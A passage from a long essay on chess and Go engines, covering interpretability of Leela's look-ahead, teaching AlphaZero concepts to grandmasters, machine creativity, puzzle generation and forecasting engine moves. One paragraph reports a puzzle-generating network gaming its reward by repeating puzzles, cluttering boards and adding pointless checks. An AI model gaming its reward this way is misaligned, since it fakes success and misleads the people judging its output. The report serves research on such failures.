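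In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) investigated whether Leela Chess Zero's policy network looks ahead when search is switched off. From 900,000 puzzles, they kept about 22,500 that Leela solved but a smaller, weaker network did not, since these were more likely to require looking ahead. In one of them, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to take it with a pawn, and White checkmates by moving a rook to h4. Leela has a separate set of activations for each square, so the researchers could test whether the activations for h4 affected its choice of the knight move.

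To find out, the researchers made a small change to the position, such as adding or removing a piece, that altered Leela's preferred move but hardly affected the weaker network. They ran Leela on the changed position, copied the activations for one square in one layer, and inserted them while Leela processed the original position. If Leela then gave the correct move a lower probability, the original activations for that square had contained information Leela needed.

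In the tenth layer, replacing the activations of the square where the player's next move would land reduced the correct move's log odds by 1.88 on average. The log odds of a probability *p* are the natural logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*), so this reduction would lower a probability of 50% to 13%. Excluding the squares directly involved in the change or the first move, the most important other square in each puzzle had an average effect of only 0.55, which would lower 50% to about 37%. The researchers also found a component that passes information from the later move's landing square back to the first move's. Setting one number in this component to zero, out of about 1.5 million of the same kind, reduced the log odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles.

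These experiments show causation as well as correlation, because the researchers changed the activations and observed the effect on the output. A probe could also predict the player's next move after the opponent's reply with 92% accuracy. But Jenner and colleagues selected puzzles in which look-ahead was likely, and they don't claim that Leela uses it in every position.

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, looked for later moves in the same network and found traces of them up to the seventh ply, though the probes were much less accurate at that distance. The network also appeared to evaluate more than one line. When Cruz disturbed the squares that mattered to one of two winning lines, the network often switched to the other. How strongly a future move affected the network's choice depended on details such as whether the pieces landed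 on the same squares, so an explanation correct for one puzzle may not apply to a similar one.

### Solutions that the network finds and then rejects

Someone who used this look-ahead to read the winning line from Leela's activations could still predict the wrong move. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) calculated which move Leela would choose if its computation stopped after each layer. In 8,648 puzzles, the correct move ranked first at an intermediate layer, but the full network chose another. The look-ahead worked much as it did in the puzzles Leela solved, so a prediction based on it would have been wrong.

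In 87.3% of these puzzles the solution involved a sacrifice, and in most cases Leela replaced the correct move with a quiet one. The researchers suspected that the last layers favour safe play, so they shifted the activations in a direction that made the network give less weight to the opponent's threats. They computed this direction from ordinary positions, not puzzles, and the shift recovered 71.7% of the lost solutions. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, Leela solved 519 more with the same shift but failed 129 that it had previously solved.

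The look-ahead explanation was therefore correct but incomplete. Caution is usually sensible in chess, but in puzzles a reckless-looking move often wins. Sandmann and colleagues note that they tested the causal explanation on only one network and can't say exactly how the network implements its caution. With its search switched on and enough time, Leela finds many of the solutions it otherwise misses.

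Their explanation correctly predicted how the network would behave in thousands of positions after a specific change. This is a demanding test, but only researchers who can alter a network can run it. A chess player who learns that Leela's policy underrates sacrifices knows something useful about Leela, but still has to work out whether a particular sacrifice is sound.

### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

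Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, tried to use AlphaZero's activations to improve human play. They searched the activations for ideas that AlphaZero used and human players did not, and then tested whether four grandmasters could learn them.

They began with positions in which two versions of AlphaZero, 75 Elo points apart, preferred different moves, on the assumption that these positions involved knowledge AlphaZero acquired late in training. In each position, the tree search produces a line that AlphaZero prefers and others that it rejects. The researchers looked for a direction *v* in the space of activations such that

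*v* · *z*⁺ ≥ *v* · *z*⁻

at every step, where *z*⁺ are the activations along the preferred line and *z*⁻ those along a rejected one. If AlphaZero chose its line to avoid something, the inequality is reversed. Among the possible directions, they took one that used as few of the activations as possible. For example, suppose a layer had only three activations, with values (3, 1, 0) in the preferred line and (1, 1, 2) in the rejected one. The direction (1, 0, 0) gives 3 for the first and 1 for the second, so the first activation alone distinguishes them. The main layer in the study had 16,384 activations. Schut and colleagues call such a direction a concept.

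Many directions found in this way would be useless or already familiar, so the researchers filtered them twice. The first filter tested whether a concept could be taught. For each concept, they collected other positions that fitted it and chose as the student an earlier version of AlphaZero that picked the same move as the final version in fewer than 20% of them. They trained the student on some of the positions and tested it on the rest. It improved more than a student trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This stage removed 97.6% of the concepts.

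The second filter tested for novelty. The researchers took the activations that AlphaZero's network produces for its own games and for grandmasters' games, and checked which set could better reconstruct each concept. They kept only the concepts that AlphaZero's games reconstructed better, which removed 27.1% of those remaining. Of 1,000 initial candidates, about 17 would pass both filters. "Novel" here means that a concept fits poorly with a sample of human games as AlphaZero's network represents them, so some player may still know the idea.

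The participants were Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave, who are thanked by name in an earlier version of the paper, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023). Each first attempted four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. They then saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred lines, without labels or verbal explanations. Finally, they attempted new puzzles for the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

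| Grandmaster | Correct before study | Correct after study | Change (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | +9 |
| All | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 | +22 |

The published article gives the fourth player's improvement as 6 points, which would be right for 7 correct answers out of 16. The paper doesn't link the scores to the players' names.

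All four experts improved on positions they had not studied, as the hardest test requires, but the evidence is thin. Across the 13 concepts, scores rose for eight, stayed the same for three and fell for two. If study made no difference and each change was equally likely to go either way, at least eight of the ten changes would be rises about one time in 18. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, which seems too small. The net gain was 11 puzzles, and since scores fell on two concepts, the eight that rose must have gained at least 13 puzzles between them. Changes that uneven give a standard error of at least 0.32 by the usual formula.

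The study also had no control group, so it can't show what caused the improvement. The researchers divided the puzzles between the two tests at random, but each test had only four per concept, so one could well have been easier than the other. The players may also have just learned to look for strange moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this, though they think such experienced players are less susceptible to it. A control group of grandmasters could have studied equally difficult AlphaZero moves that did not share the concepts, then taken the same final test. When the researchers made a similar comparison for the student network, training on a concept's positions also improved its play in random positions, so some of what it learned was general.

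One of the puzzles shows how hard it is to say what a player has learned. The grandmaster chose to develop White's bishop directly to e3. AlphaZero first puts it on g5, provoking Black to attack it with a pawn on h6, and then retreats it to e3. The resulting positions differ only in Black's pawn on h6. Schut and colleagues emphasise a line in which White later gives up the queen for a bishop and a knight. With the pawn on h6, Black's king is exposed and White stands better, but without it White is lost. The grandmaster praised the move for other reasons, because the pawn's advance makes one of Black's plans less attractive and gives White a target for an attack on that side. Both explanations are plausible and they are compatible, but neither the player nor the researchers could say which one decided AlphaZero's choice. The grandmaster solved none of four puzzles for this concept at first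 and two of four later.

Counting matches with AlphaZero's moves can overstate or understate how well grandmasters understand a concept. One grandmaster found the right pawn move before studying the concept, but afterwards said that they had missed a queen manoeuvre that made the plan work. On a new puzzle for the same concept, they rejected AlphaZero's move because of a reply that AlphaZero rated as harmless. Their first answer had therefore earned full credit for partial understanding. In other cases, grandmasters mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments but chose a different one. They may have understood the idea but not trusted it, or preferred a move that was easier to handle against a human opponent. AlphaZero evaluates moves against an opponent as strong as itself, while grandmasters often choose a slightly weaker move that gives a person more chances to go wrong.

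### Professional Go after AlphaGo

Go professionals have had years to learn from engines, and their games form a much larger record than four grandmasters' answers to puzzles. Researchers usually judge a human move by how much it lowers the player's chance of winning, as estimated by an engine. According to *Computers and chess masters*, a review of AI's effect on elite players, Choi and colleagues found that the quality of moves in Go was fairly stable until a free engine of the new type appeared in early 2017. Quality then rose by more than half a percentage point within a year, and the gain levelled off at about two percentage points in less than two years. Younger players improved considerably more than older ones.

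A natural experiment in South Korea provides better evidence than the timing alone that engines caused the improvement. The review reports that Go players serving in the army had no access to the engines and did not improve significantly, while their peers did. This makes it unlikely that a general change in training or competition explains the trend, though military service may also have held players back in other ways.

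In a 2023 *PNAS* paper, Shin and colleagues asked whether players were also trying new moves. According to the review, they found that novelty and move quality were positively associated after the new engines arrived. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*, a study of Go openings up to 2024, reports that Shin and colleagues found a remarkable increase in opening innovation in games from 2018 to 2021, along with better moves.

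This association could mean that professionals understood the engines well enough to invent good moves of their own, but memorisation could also produce it. If a player memorises an engine's recommendation that no one has played before and uses it in a tournament, the move counts as new, and an engine will also rate it highly. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* describes a comparison of 300 years of human games with the choices of a program similar to AlphaGo Zero, a successor of AlphaGo that learned only from self-play. Agreement between people and the program has risen steeply since 2017. The paper suggests that people copy the program's solutions and pass them on, but presents this as a hypothesis.

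Copying works best in the opening, where the same positions recur, and soon becomes impractical. If a player prepares for three plausible replies to each of their moves, they have 3¹⁰, or about 59,000, lines to remember after ten exchanges and about 3.5 billion after twenty. Some lines lead to the same position, but not nearly enough to make memorising them feasible. Before his match with KataGo in July 2026, Shin Jin-seo told the Kyunghyang Shinmun that from the middle game on, a player cannot memorise every move and has to rely on their own thinking.

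Gains in the middle game would therefore be better evidence of understanding than gains in the opening, unless they come only from reaching a better position. A more direct test would be to move one stone in a well-known engine line so that the memorised reply no longer works, and see whether professionals still play that reply.

Professionals believe that understanding an engine's moves matters. The Korean journalist 장 (2026) reports in *알파고 이후 AI 고도화… 쓸수록 새로운 '인간의 수' 나온다* on a public conversation in September 2026, in which Lee Sedol said a player who understands about three in ten of an engine's moves can be among the top-ranked. Lee, who retired in 2019, described the gap between himself and Shin Jin-seo as the distance between heaven and earth, and attributed it to progress in AI. He also said that after years of study, players understand the engines much better and have begun to play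 a distinctively human kind of Go again.

That last remark suggests understanding more than copying, because a player who only repeated engine moves would have no basis for departing from them successfully. But it is one former champion's impression, and "three out of ten" is a rough estimate. If the figure is roughly right, even some of the world's best players do not understand most of the engine moves they study.

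## Are surprising machine moves creative?

Lee Sedol said he had thought of AlphaGo as merely a machine that calculated probabilities, until move 37 changed his mind. "Surely, AlphaGo is creative," he concluded, as quoted on Google DeepMind's page about the program. Fan Hui, writing for Google Arts & Culture, called the move a moment of inspiration. According to VietNamNet's *10 năm AlphaGo*, Sergey Brin, a co-founder of Google, which owns DeepMind, said while AlphaGo was leading 3–0 that it really had intuition and played more beautiful moves than most people could think of. In *From games to biology and beyond*, an essay for the match's tenth anniversary, Hassabis (2026) describes move 37 as a "creative spark" and as evidence that the program could go beyond imitating experts.

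In a documentary about the match, one of DeepMind's engineers called AlphaGo "really a very, very simple program" (quoted in Dean, 2026, *AlphaGo, Ten Years Later*). Dean, who teaches reinforcement learning at Cornell University, basically agrees. Most of AlphaGo's parts are familiar to her students, and Go programs had used its kind of tree search since the 2000s. The new idea was to plug trained networks into that search, which the team did on a very large scale and with careful engineering.

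Lee and the engineer may both be right, because Lee was judging a move and the engineer was describing how the program works. But Lee was wrong to contrast creativity with calculating probabilities. AlphaGo found move 37 by calculating probabilities, so the move can't be evidence that the program was doing something else. Either such a calculation can be creative, or a move can look creative when it isn't.

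### New, surprising and valuable

In her 1990 book *The Creative Mind*, the philosopher Margaret Boden defined creativity as the ability to come up with ideas or artefacts that are new, surprising and valuable. An idea can be new to the person who has it or new in history. A pupil who works out a known theorem without help is creative in the first sense only.

Almost any Go position after 36 moves is new, so any reply to it is new in a trivial sense. The idea of a shoulder hit on the fifth line in such an open area may be new in a more interesting sense. The evidence that it was new in history is mainly the word of experts such as Fan Hui, who said he had never seen a person play such a move. It may not have been new to AlphaGo. The program's value network had learned from self-play, and if similar moves had often led to wins there, the network would have rated the resulting positions highly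 before the match. In that case, unlike the pupil's idea, AlphaGo's was new in history but familiar to the program, and any creative step took place during training.

Whether the move was surprising depends on the observer. AlphaGo's estimate of a one in ten thousand chance that a human would play it describes strong players on an online server, and may not apply to a professional like Lee. The estimate is also not a strong player's judgement of the move. Dean reports that the network that produced it, playing without search, won only 11% of its games against Pachi, an older program that rarely beat the strongest amateurs.

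Surprise can be measured without relying on spectators, by how far the search moved away from the network's first estimate. Suppose AlphaGo's search ended with 60% of its visits on move 37. The move's share would then have risen from 0.0001 to 0.6, a factor of 6,000, or about 12.6 bits. A move that the network favoured from the start would score close to zero, even if it astonished the audience.

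Value is easier to establish in Go than in painting. Hassabis, in his contribution to the Google Arts & Culture page, points out that anyone can play an original move by playing at random, so a move is creative only if it is also effective. He writes in the 2026 essay that about a hundred moves after move 37, the stone was in exactly the right place for AlphaGo to win. But the win doesn't show that the move caused it. A better measure would be the chance of winning after move 37 minus the chance after the best alternative. Hassabis doesn't give either figure, but if they were 55% and 54%, the move was worth one percentage point. Google DeepMind also credits the move with upending centuries of traditional wisdom, which would make it valuable to other players even if it made little difference to the game.

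Lee's move 78 in game 4 meets the same conditions, and Google DeepMind calls it just as unlikely and inventive as AlphaGo's move 37. Anyone who calls Lee's move creative only because it was improbable and effective should call AlphaGo's creative too. Treating the two differently requires a further condition about how the player arrived at the move.

### Exploring a game and inventing one

Boden also distinguished three kinds of creativity. Combinational creativity joins familiar ideas in an unfamiliar way, as a poetic image does. Exploratory creativity finds new possibilities within an accepted style or set of rules. Transformational creativity changes the style or the rules, so that people can have ideas that were impossible before.

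If the rules of Go define what is possible, move 37 was exploratory, as is every other legal move. If the limits are instead what trained players are willing to consider, the move looks transformational, because it led people to doubt a convention about the fifth line. Any transformation took place in human Go and not in the program, because AlphaGo had no rule against such moves and had learned only that people rarely play them.

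AlphaGo Zero, the successor that learned without human games, did change its own way of playing. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) quotes AlphaGo's lead researcher, David Silver, who regards self-play as a creative process. Silver describes how AlphaGo Zero discarded some of the joseki, opening patterns that people had refined over thousands of years, for patterns that people did not know. It had found the human patterns by itself, so it was replacing its own earlier play. This is closer to transformation than move 37 was, although the rules and the goal stayed the same and the change came from many small adjustments to a network.

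Hassabis sees move 37 as only a glimpse of what machines might do. He writes that for true original invention, a system would have to invent a game as deep, elegant and worthy of study as Go. This would be transformational creativity under any interpretation of the term, because the inventor has to choose the rules and the goal. A program can easily generate rules for new games, but people might need decades of play to find out whether one of those games is deep.

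Hassabis proposes inventing a game as a standard for artificial general intelligence, a system that could match human abilities across the board. It would be too strict as a test of creativity in general, since Lee Sedol did not invent a game and hardly anyone would call his play uncreative.

### Lovelace's objection and Turing's reply

In 1843 the mathematician Ada Lovelace wrote that the Analytical Engine, Charles Babbage's unfinished mechanical computer, could not originate anything and could do only "whatever we know how to order it to perform". On this view, any credit for move 37 belongs to AlphaGo's programmers.

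New Scientist quotes Lovelace's words and contrasts them with AlphaGo. None of AlphaGo's programmers could come close to beating a player like Lee, and they did not understand the program's strategies. They could not have ordered it to play move 37, because they didn't know the move was good.

The programmers ordered AlphaGo to follow a procedure for learning and searching, and it did so exactly. Lovelace's claim is therefore true if "order" means specifying the procedure, but false if it means specifying the results. Only the second meaning would support her conclusion that the machine originates nothing. The same distinction applies without machine learning, since people chose all of Deep Blue's patterns and values and its developers still mistook some of its good moves for bugs.

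Turing answered Lovelace in the 1950 paper that also described his unpredictable program at Manchester. He wrote that machines often surprised him, mostly because he had made mistakes in his hurried attempts to work out what to expect. He argued that people who think a machine can't surprise anyone assume that whoever knows a fact immediately knows all its consequences. He thought philosophers and mathematicians were especially prone to this error.

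Turing expected critics to say that his surprise at a machine came from a creative act in his own mind, and that the machine deserved no credit. He replied that being surprised requires the same mental act whether the cause is a person, a book or a machine. He also doubted that people could meet Lovelace's standard of originality, since nobody can be sure that their original work did not grow from what others taught them.

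Machines' ability to surprise people is a good reply to the claim that they do only what their makers foresee, but a weak argument for creativity. As Turing's own explanation shows, the surprise can come from a person's mistake. If he expected 144 because of a slip in his arithmetic and the machine printed 132, a correct multiplication would have surprised him.

### What an observer's surprise shows

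Surprise depends on the observer's knowledge as well as on the move. A student who has grown up with Go engines may find a shoulder hit on the fifth line, such as AlphaGo's move 37, unremarkable. If surprise were evidence of creativity in the program, move 37 would have become less creative as more people studied it, although AlphaGo's choice has not changed.

A run of moves that are both surprising and good is better evidence. Suppose three of the 325 empty points on a Go board are equally good and the rest are worse. A player choosing at random would pick one of the three about once in 108 moves, and five times in a row about once in 15 billion attempts. An observer who sees this can rule out luck and conclude that something is selecting good moves.

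A machine that plays surprising moves might be selecting them by search, by trained judgement or from memory, and the observer's surprise doesn't show which. An endgame tablebase is the extreme case. Its moves are always perfect and they surprised a grandmaster, but the program only looks them up.

### Judging the player or the move

Some people hold that creativity requires intention, understanding or a choice of goals, not just new, surprising and valuable results. Waves can arrange pebbles in a beautiful pattern that nobody has seen before, but people don't call the sea creative. Tablebases show that even a long series of excellent results can come from a process that doesn't seem creative.

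Unlike the sea, AlphaGo compared alternatives and selected one for its value. Those who think creativity requires more can point out that it selected moves only for their chance of winning. It had no reason to prefer a beautiful move to a routine one with the same chance. It could not explain why move 37 was good, and it did not know that the move went against what teachers say about the fifth line. People also chose the game and the goal.

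These requirements are hard to apply to people consistently. Hassabis says on the Google Arts & Culture page that top Go players often explain a move by saying that it "felt right" rather than by describing an explicit plan. If creativity required a player to know the reasons for a move, many admired human moves would not count as creative. Neither Lee nor AlphaGo chose the rules or the goal of Go. Lee did choose to become a Go player, and to stop in 2019, but a composer who writes a piece to order can be creative without having chosen the task.

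Others judge creativity by the moves themselves. Go players admire centuries-old games based on the record of the moves, without knowing what the masters who played them had in mind, so it seems fair to judge a program's games the same way. On this view, it also doesn't matter that the program is simple, because a single nerve cell is simple compared with a person, and no one takes this as proof that people can't be creative.

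Endgame tablebases, which look up moves in a database of solved positions, are a serious problem for the view that creativity depends only on the moves produced. Anyone who holds that view would have to call a tablebase the most creative endgame player of all. So how a player arrives at a move seems to matter, even if the player doesn't have to be able to explain it. Part of the dispute is therefore about how players find their moves, which researchers can investigate.

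Halina (2021), in *Insightful artificial intelligence*, applies the standards of comparative psychology, which studies the minds of different animal species, to AlphaGo. Psychologists speak of insight when an animal solves a new problem without first trying many actions. In the best-known experiments, which Wolfgang Köhler ran in the 1910s, chimpanzees stacked boxes to reach fruit hung too high for them. One explanation is that the animal tries out possible actions in its mind. Halina argues that AlphaGo's tree search is a form of this mental scenario building, because the program examines the consequences of moves it has not played.

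An animal's insight can also draw on what it knows from other situations. A chimpanzee that has climbed on boxes in play can use them to get food. In the abstract of *Creativity and AI*, a 2020 talk, Halina concludes that AlphaGo lacks this domain generality but has a different capacity for creativity. The trained AlphaGo can't use what it knows about Go to solve a problem outside the game. Both of Halina's claims are about how the program works, and a tablebase would have neither of these components of creative problem solving.

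### A team of different players

In *Diversifying AI*, Zahavy, Veeriah and colleagues (2023) tried to make AlphaZero more creative. They began with puzzles that people had composed or collected to confuse chess programs, most of which human players can solve. With a million simulations per position, a smaller version of AlphaZero solved 11.8% of one set and 3.6% of another. When the team had it practise from the puzzle positions, without showing it the solutions, these figures rose to 76.5% and 96.2%. AlphaZero's method could therefore solve most of the puzzles, but self-play had never led it to positions like these.

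The team's remedy was to train ten players within one network, with an extra input telling the network which player it was. One of them, player 0, received a reward only for results. The others also received a reward for putting their pieces on different squares from the most similar teammate. If *d* is the difference between the two players' average piece placements and ℓ is a target, the reward for moving further apart is proportional to

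1 − (*d*/ℓ)³

This factor is 0.875 at half the target distance, zero at the target, and −2.4 at one and a half times the target. The negative value pulls the two players back together, so that neither plays badly just to be different.

With the largest search, the ten players together solved 15.8% more puzzles than player 0 in a set of 200 that computer-chess enthusiasts had collected. This figure counts a puzzle as solved if any player found the answer. In practice, the program also has to choose which player's answer to use. When it used the search statistics to choose, the gain was 9.2%, and on some other sets it was close to zero.

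In whole games, Player 0 was 30 Elo points stronger than AlphaZero, and choosing the most suitable player from the team for each opening raised the lead to 50 points. The choice was based on the players' scores in other games from the same opening.

Zahavy and colleagues call this creativity through diversity. In Boden's terms, the team produced ideas that were valuable and new relative to one another, but the evidence that they were new in history is weak. In eight popular openings, grandmasters had already played every move the team chose. Over 3,233 opening positions, the ten players suggested an average of 2.45 different moves with 400 simulations each, but only 1.65 with 100,000. Deeper search may reduce the differences because it tends to lead players to the same best move. The differences may also have been largest at 400 simulations because the players had trained with that number.

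### Generating puzzles that surprise

In *Generating Creative Chess Puzzles*, Feng, Veeriah and colleagues (2025) had a program invent positions rather than play moves. They wanted each puzzle to have only one good answer, and a counter-intuitive one, so they needed a formula for both properties.

A position counts as having a single good answer if the winning chances after the best move are at least 0.5 higher than after the second-best, on a scale from −1 to 1. *Conditional Generation of Creative Chess Puzzles with Diffusion Models* (Selkee, Rissanen and colleagues, 2026) gives the formula for converting Stockfish's evaluation into winning chances. If the second-best move leads to an equal position, the best move has to give an advantage of about three pawns.

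Counter-intuitiveness depends mainly on how long Stockfish takes to find the best move:

*r* = 0.8 · *d*/50 − 0.1 · *v*/9

Here *d* is the search depth at which Stockfish first finds the move, up to a maximum of 50, and *v* is the value of any piece the move captures, from 1 for a pawn to 9 for a queen. Captures reduce the score because players look at them first. A position qualifies if *r* is above 0.1, which requires a depth of at least 7 for a move that captures nothing and at least 13 for a move that captures a queen.

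Deep Blue's bishop move in game 2 against Kasparov shows how the two conditions differ. Deep Blue first ranked it best at 11 plies, which would give *r* = 0.18 if its depths were comparable with Stockfish's. That value would make the move counter-intuitive, but the position would fall far short of being a puzzle because the queen move scored only 0.05 pawns less.

The formula measures surprise against a shallow search by Stockfish, which stands in for human intuition. Feng and colleagues chose the formula's weights using 84 positions they had sorted by hand, then tested it on 41 others. Its average precision was 0.74, where 1 would mean it ranked every counter-intuitive position above all the rest. The formula captures some, but far from all, of what people find counter-intuitive.

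The researchers first trained a network to imitate puzzles from Lichess, and 0.22% of the positions it generated met both conditions. They then rewarded it for generating such positions, which raised the rate to 2.5%, slightly above the 2.1% rate among the Lichess puzzles.

In early attempts, the network earned the reward without making good puzzles. It produced the same puzzle again and again, or added pieces until the board looked absurd. It also gave the defender pointless checks, which made Stockfish take longer to find the solution but made the puzzle no more interesting to a person. The researchers had to add rules about variety and realism. Surprising an observer is not enough for creativity, because the puzzles with pointless checks did that and were still not a success.

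Selkee and colleagues built a similar generator that lets a user ask for a theme or specify part of the position. One version raised the share of positions with a single good move from 43.7% to 66.2%, but the share of these that were counter-intuitive fell from 0.93% to 0.36%. Another version raised the counter-intuitive share to 2.23% but produced fewer positions with a single good move.

Feng and colleagues also asked eight strong players to rate ten puzzles from each of four sources, in random order, on a scale from 0 to 3. One source, the "booklet", contained the best generated puzzles, which experienced players had helped pick by hand.

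| Source | Creativity | Fun | Counter-intuitiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Booklet | 2.48 | 2.56 | 2.12 |
| Chess books | 2.39 | 2.22 | 2.05 |
| Generated, selected automatically | 2.10 | 1.96 | 1.98 |
| Lichess | 1.70 | 1.49 | 1.70 |

The booklet scored only 0.09 points higher than the chess books for creativity, while the standard deviations of these ratings are 0.25 and 0.39. With so few puzzles and raters, the difference could easily be chance. The automatically selected puzzles scored lower than the books, so human selection may explain much of the booklet's success. But these puzzles also scored 0.4 points higher than the Lichess puzzles the network had learned from, so the program apparently did more than reproduce the quality of its examples.

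Veeriah, Barbero and colleagues (2025) report in *Evaluating In Silico Creativity* that three well-known chess authors, Amatzia Avni, Jonathan Levitt and Matthew Sadler, then reviewed the booklet. The reviewers were generally positive, but they found some puzzles trivial or unrealistic and thought the puzzles lacked the depth of traditional compositions. Levitt thought the endgame puzzles had the potential to win prizes but were not yet good enough.

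The three rarely agreed on their favourites, but they did agree on a puzzle in which White leaves both rooks open to capture and then quietly moves the queen back to the corner, where it starts a decisive attack. Sadler also singled out a puzzle in which a pawn becomes a knight instead of a queen and threatens a smothered mate, in which a knight checkmates a king trapped by its own pieces. Both ideas are familiar to chess players, but he had never seen them together, which makes the puzzle a good example of Boden's combinational creativity. His only regret was that Black can avoid the mate and make White work hard for the win.

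## Which forecasting methods can be applied to a game program?

A forecaster can predict an engine's moves without deciding whether they are creative. The choice of method depends on whether the forecast concerns the next move, the result of a game or the strength of engines ten years from now. The most accurate way to predict the next move is to run the same engine on another computer and see what it plays, which requires no knowledge of chess.

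### Running a copy

The argument that an observer can't name every move of a stronger player doesn't rule out running a copy of the program, because it applies only to an observer without another program to help. But the copy has to match the original in many ways, including the program version and the network. If the engine makes random choices, the copy also needs the same random seed, the number from which a program calculates its apparently random numbers. For example, when a user sets Stockfish to a lower skill level, it adds a partly random bonus to the score of each candidate move and plays the move with the highest total.

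The copy also has to search as far as the original. In a tournament, an engine stops searching when its time runs out, so a copy on a slower processor examines fewer positions and may choose a different move. When Deep Blue chose its bishop move in game 2, it finished the 11-ply search after 182 seconds and ran out of time at 199. A copy running 10% slower would have needed about 202 seconds to finish that search, and might have played the queen move.

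An engine's output can also depend on what it has stored in memory. The engine keeps a table of positions it has already searched, called the hash table, so that it can reuse a result when it reaches the same position by a different order of moves. In *stockfish different evaluation values*, a discussion among chess programmers, one user got identical output from Stockfish on a single thread, but only if he restarted the engine before each run. He supposed that it otherwise reused stored results. A copy started in the middle of a game has an empty table, unlike the original, so it may play differently.

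An exact copy of an engine's run is usually impossible once the engine uses several threads. Threads are streams of instructions that a processor runs in parallel, and in a chess engine they normally share one hash table. Suppose thread 1 reaches a position that thread 2 is also examining. In the original run, thread 2 has already stored a score, and thread 1 uses it. In the copy, thread 2 is a microsecond late, so thread 1 searches the position itself, perhaps to a different depth, and gets a slightly different score. That score can change which lines the search prunes next, and the two runs diverge.

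The timing varies because the threads compete for the processor with everything else on the computer, as the programmer H. G. Muller explains in *arm 1 cpu 1 thread and stockfish nondeterministic*. Cardoso, in *Parallel search*, asked whether it was a bug that his four-thread engine examined a slightly different number of positions on every run, and another programmer told him it was absolutely normal. Programmers can make the threads wait for one another so that a search to a fixed depth repeats exactly, but the waiting slows the search.

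The user amchess (2023) raised the same problem with Stockfish in *Stockfish randomicity*. One reply described even the single-threaded search as "a kind of fake determinism", because changing the size of the hash table is enough to change the moves. Such changes should matter most where two moves are almost equally good. In *stockfish different evaluation values*, Stockfish chose a move it scored at −0.52 pawns in one run and a different move it scored at −0.50 in another. If every alternative to the best move loses a rook, small differences in timing will hardly ever affect the choice.

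The forecaster can turn this variation into a probability by repeating the search many times with slightly different starting conditions and counting the results, as the programmer Connor McMonigle pointed out in amchess's discussion. If 70 runs out of 100 end with move A and 30 with move B, the forecast is 70% for A. Those 100 runs take a hundred times as much computing as the move itself. Whole games are harder to predict than single moves, because a copy of the engine supplies only one side's moves. Against a human opponent, the forecaster has to wait for each reply before running the copy again.

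### Predicting moves without the engine

If the engine isn't available but its games are, a forecaster can train a network to imitate it, as McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg did for human players with Maia. The network gives each legal move a probability *p*, and training reduces the average of −ln *p* for the moves the engine actually played. The penalty is 0.69 if the network gave the played move a probability of 50%, and 4.61 if it gave it 1%. Someone with temporary access to the engine can generate as many training games as they like. Once trained, the network forecasts a move in a fraction of a second.

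AlphaZero and Leela each contain a policy network that imitates the engine's own search. They still need the search because the network does not always pick the move that the search would choose. The two differ where calculation overturns the network's first choice, and people are likely to be surprised in the same positions. An imitation can also become outdated. In the Ruy Lopez opening, AlphaZero preferred different moves after different training runs, so a model trained on one version's games would have been badly wrong about another.

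A forecaster with neither the engine nor its games can use the intentional stance and name the best move they can find. A second engine can make up for the forecaster's weaker play, but it can't reliably identify which of several good moves the first engine will choose, as the 47% agreement between Stockfish and Leela shows. A better method is to spread the probability over several moves according to how good they are. Regan does this for human players and judges his probabilities by how well their errors average out over hundreds of moves. He could fit the same model to an engine's games.

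The simplest method is to count past moves, which works where the same position has occurred often, as in the opening. If an engine reached a position 300 times and always played the same move, it will very probably play it again. After only three occurrences, the evidence is much weaker. One common correction adds an imaginary game for each plausible move. With four plausible moves, the estimated probability that the engine repeats its move is (3 + 1)/(3 + 4), or 57%, after three games out of three, and 301/304, or 99%, after 300 out of 300. By the middle of a game the position is usually new, so the forecaster has to count "similar" positions instead. Two positions that differ by one pawn may look similar but have different best moves, as in the puzzle from the grandmaster study, where the pawn on h6 changed the best move.

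### Ratings as forecasts of results

For results, the standard method uses only two numbers. If players A and B have Elo ratings *R*_A and *R*_B, A's expected score is

*E* = 1 / (1 + 10^((*R*_B − *R*_A)/400))

where a win counts 1, a draw ½ and a loss 0. For a lead of 100 points, the power of ten is 10^(−0.25), or 0.56, and *E* = 1/1.56 = 0.64.

| Lead in points | Expected score | Ratio of A's score to B's |
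|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 1 to 1 |
| 100 | 0.64 | 1.8 to 1 |
| 400 | 0.91 | 10 to 1 |
| 800 | 0.99 | 100 to 1 |

In the Elo formula, every 400 points of rating difference multiplies the ratio of the players' expected scores by ten. This relies on the strong assumption that only the rating difference matters. If A leads B by 400 points and B leads C by 400, the formula predicts a ratio of 100 to 1 for A against C, even if they have never met and regardless of how well C's style suits A.

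The ratings come from earlier results. After each game, the system changes a player's rating by *K*(*S* − *E*), where *S* is the actual score, *E* is the expected score and *K* is a constant. With *K* = 20, a player rated 100 points above the opponent gains 7.2 points for a win and loses 12.8 for a defeat. If the rating is right, these changes cancel out over many games.

Measuring a rating precisely takes many games. Over 100 games between equal players, chance alone typically shifts the score by up to 5 percentage points, or about 35 Elo points. With 10,000 games, the typical error falls to about 3.5 Elo points. Regan notes that 100 games in a year is a lot for any human player. The Stockfish developers typically need tens of thousands of games to measure the small differences between top engines.

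Draws make the expected score a poor guide to the chance of winning. AlphaZero won 28 games against Stockfish and drew 72, so it scored 64 points out of 100. That is exactly what the formula predicts for a lead of 100 points. But anyone who had taken 0.64 for its chance of winning a game would have expected 64 wins. To separate the outcomes, the forecaster also needs the probability *d* of a draw:

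chance of a win = *E* − *d*/2
chance of a loss = 1 − *E* − *d*/2

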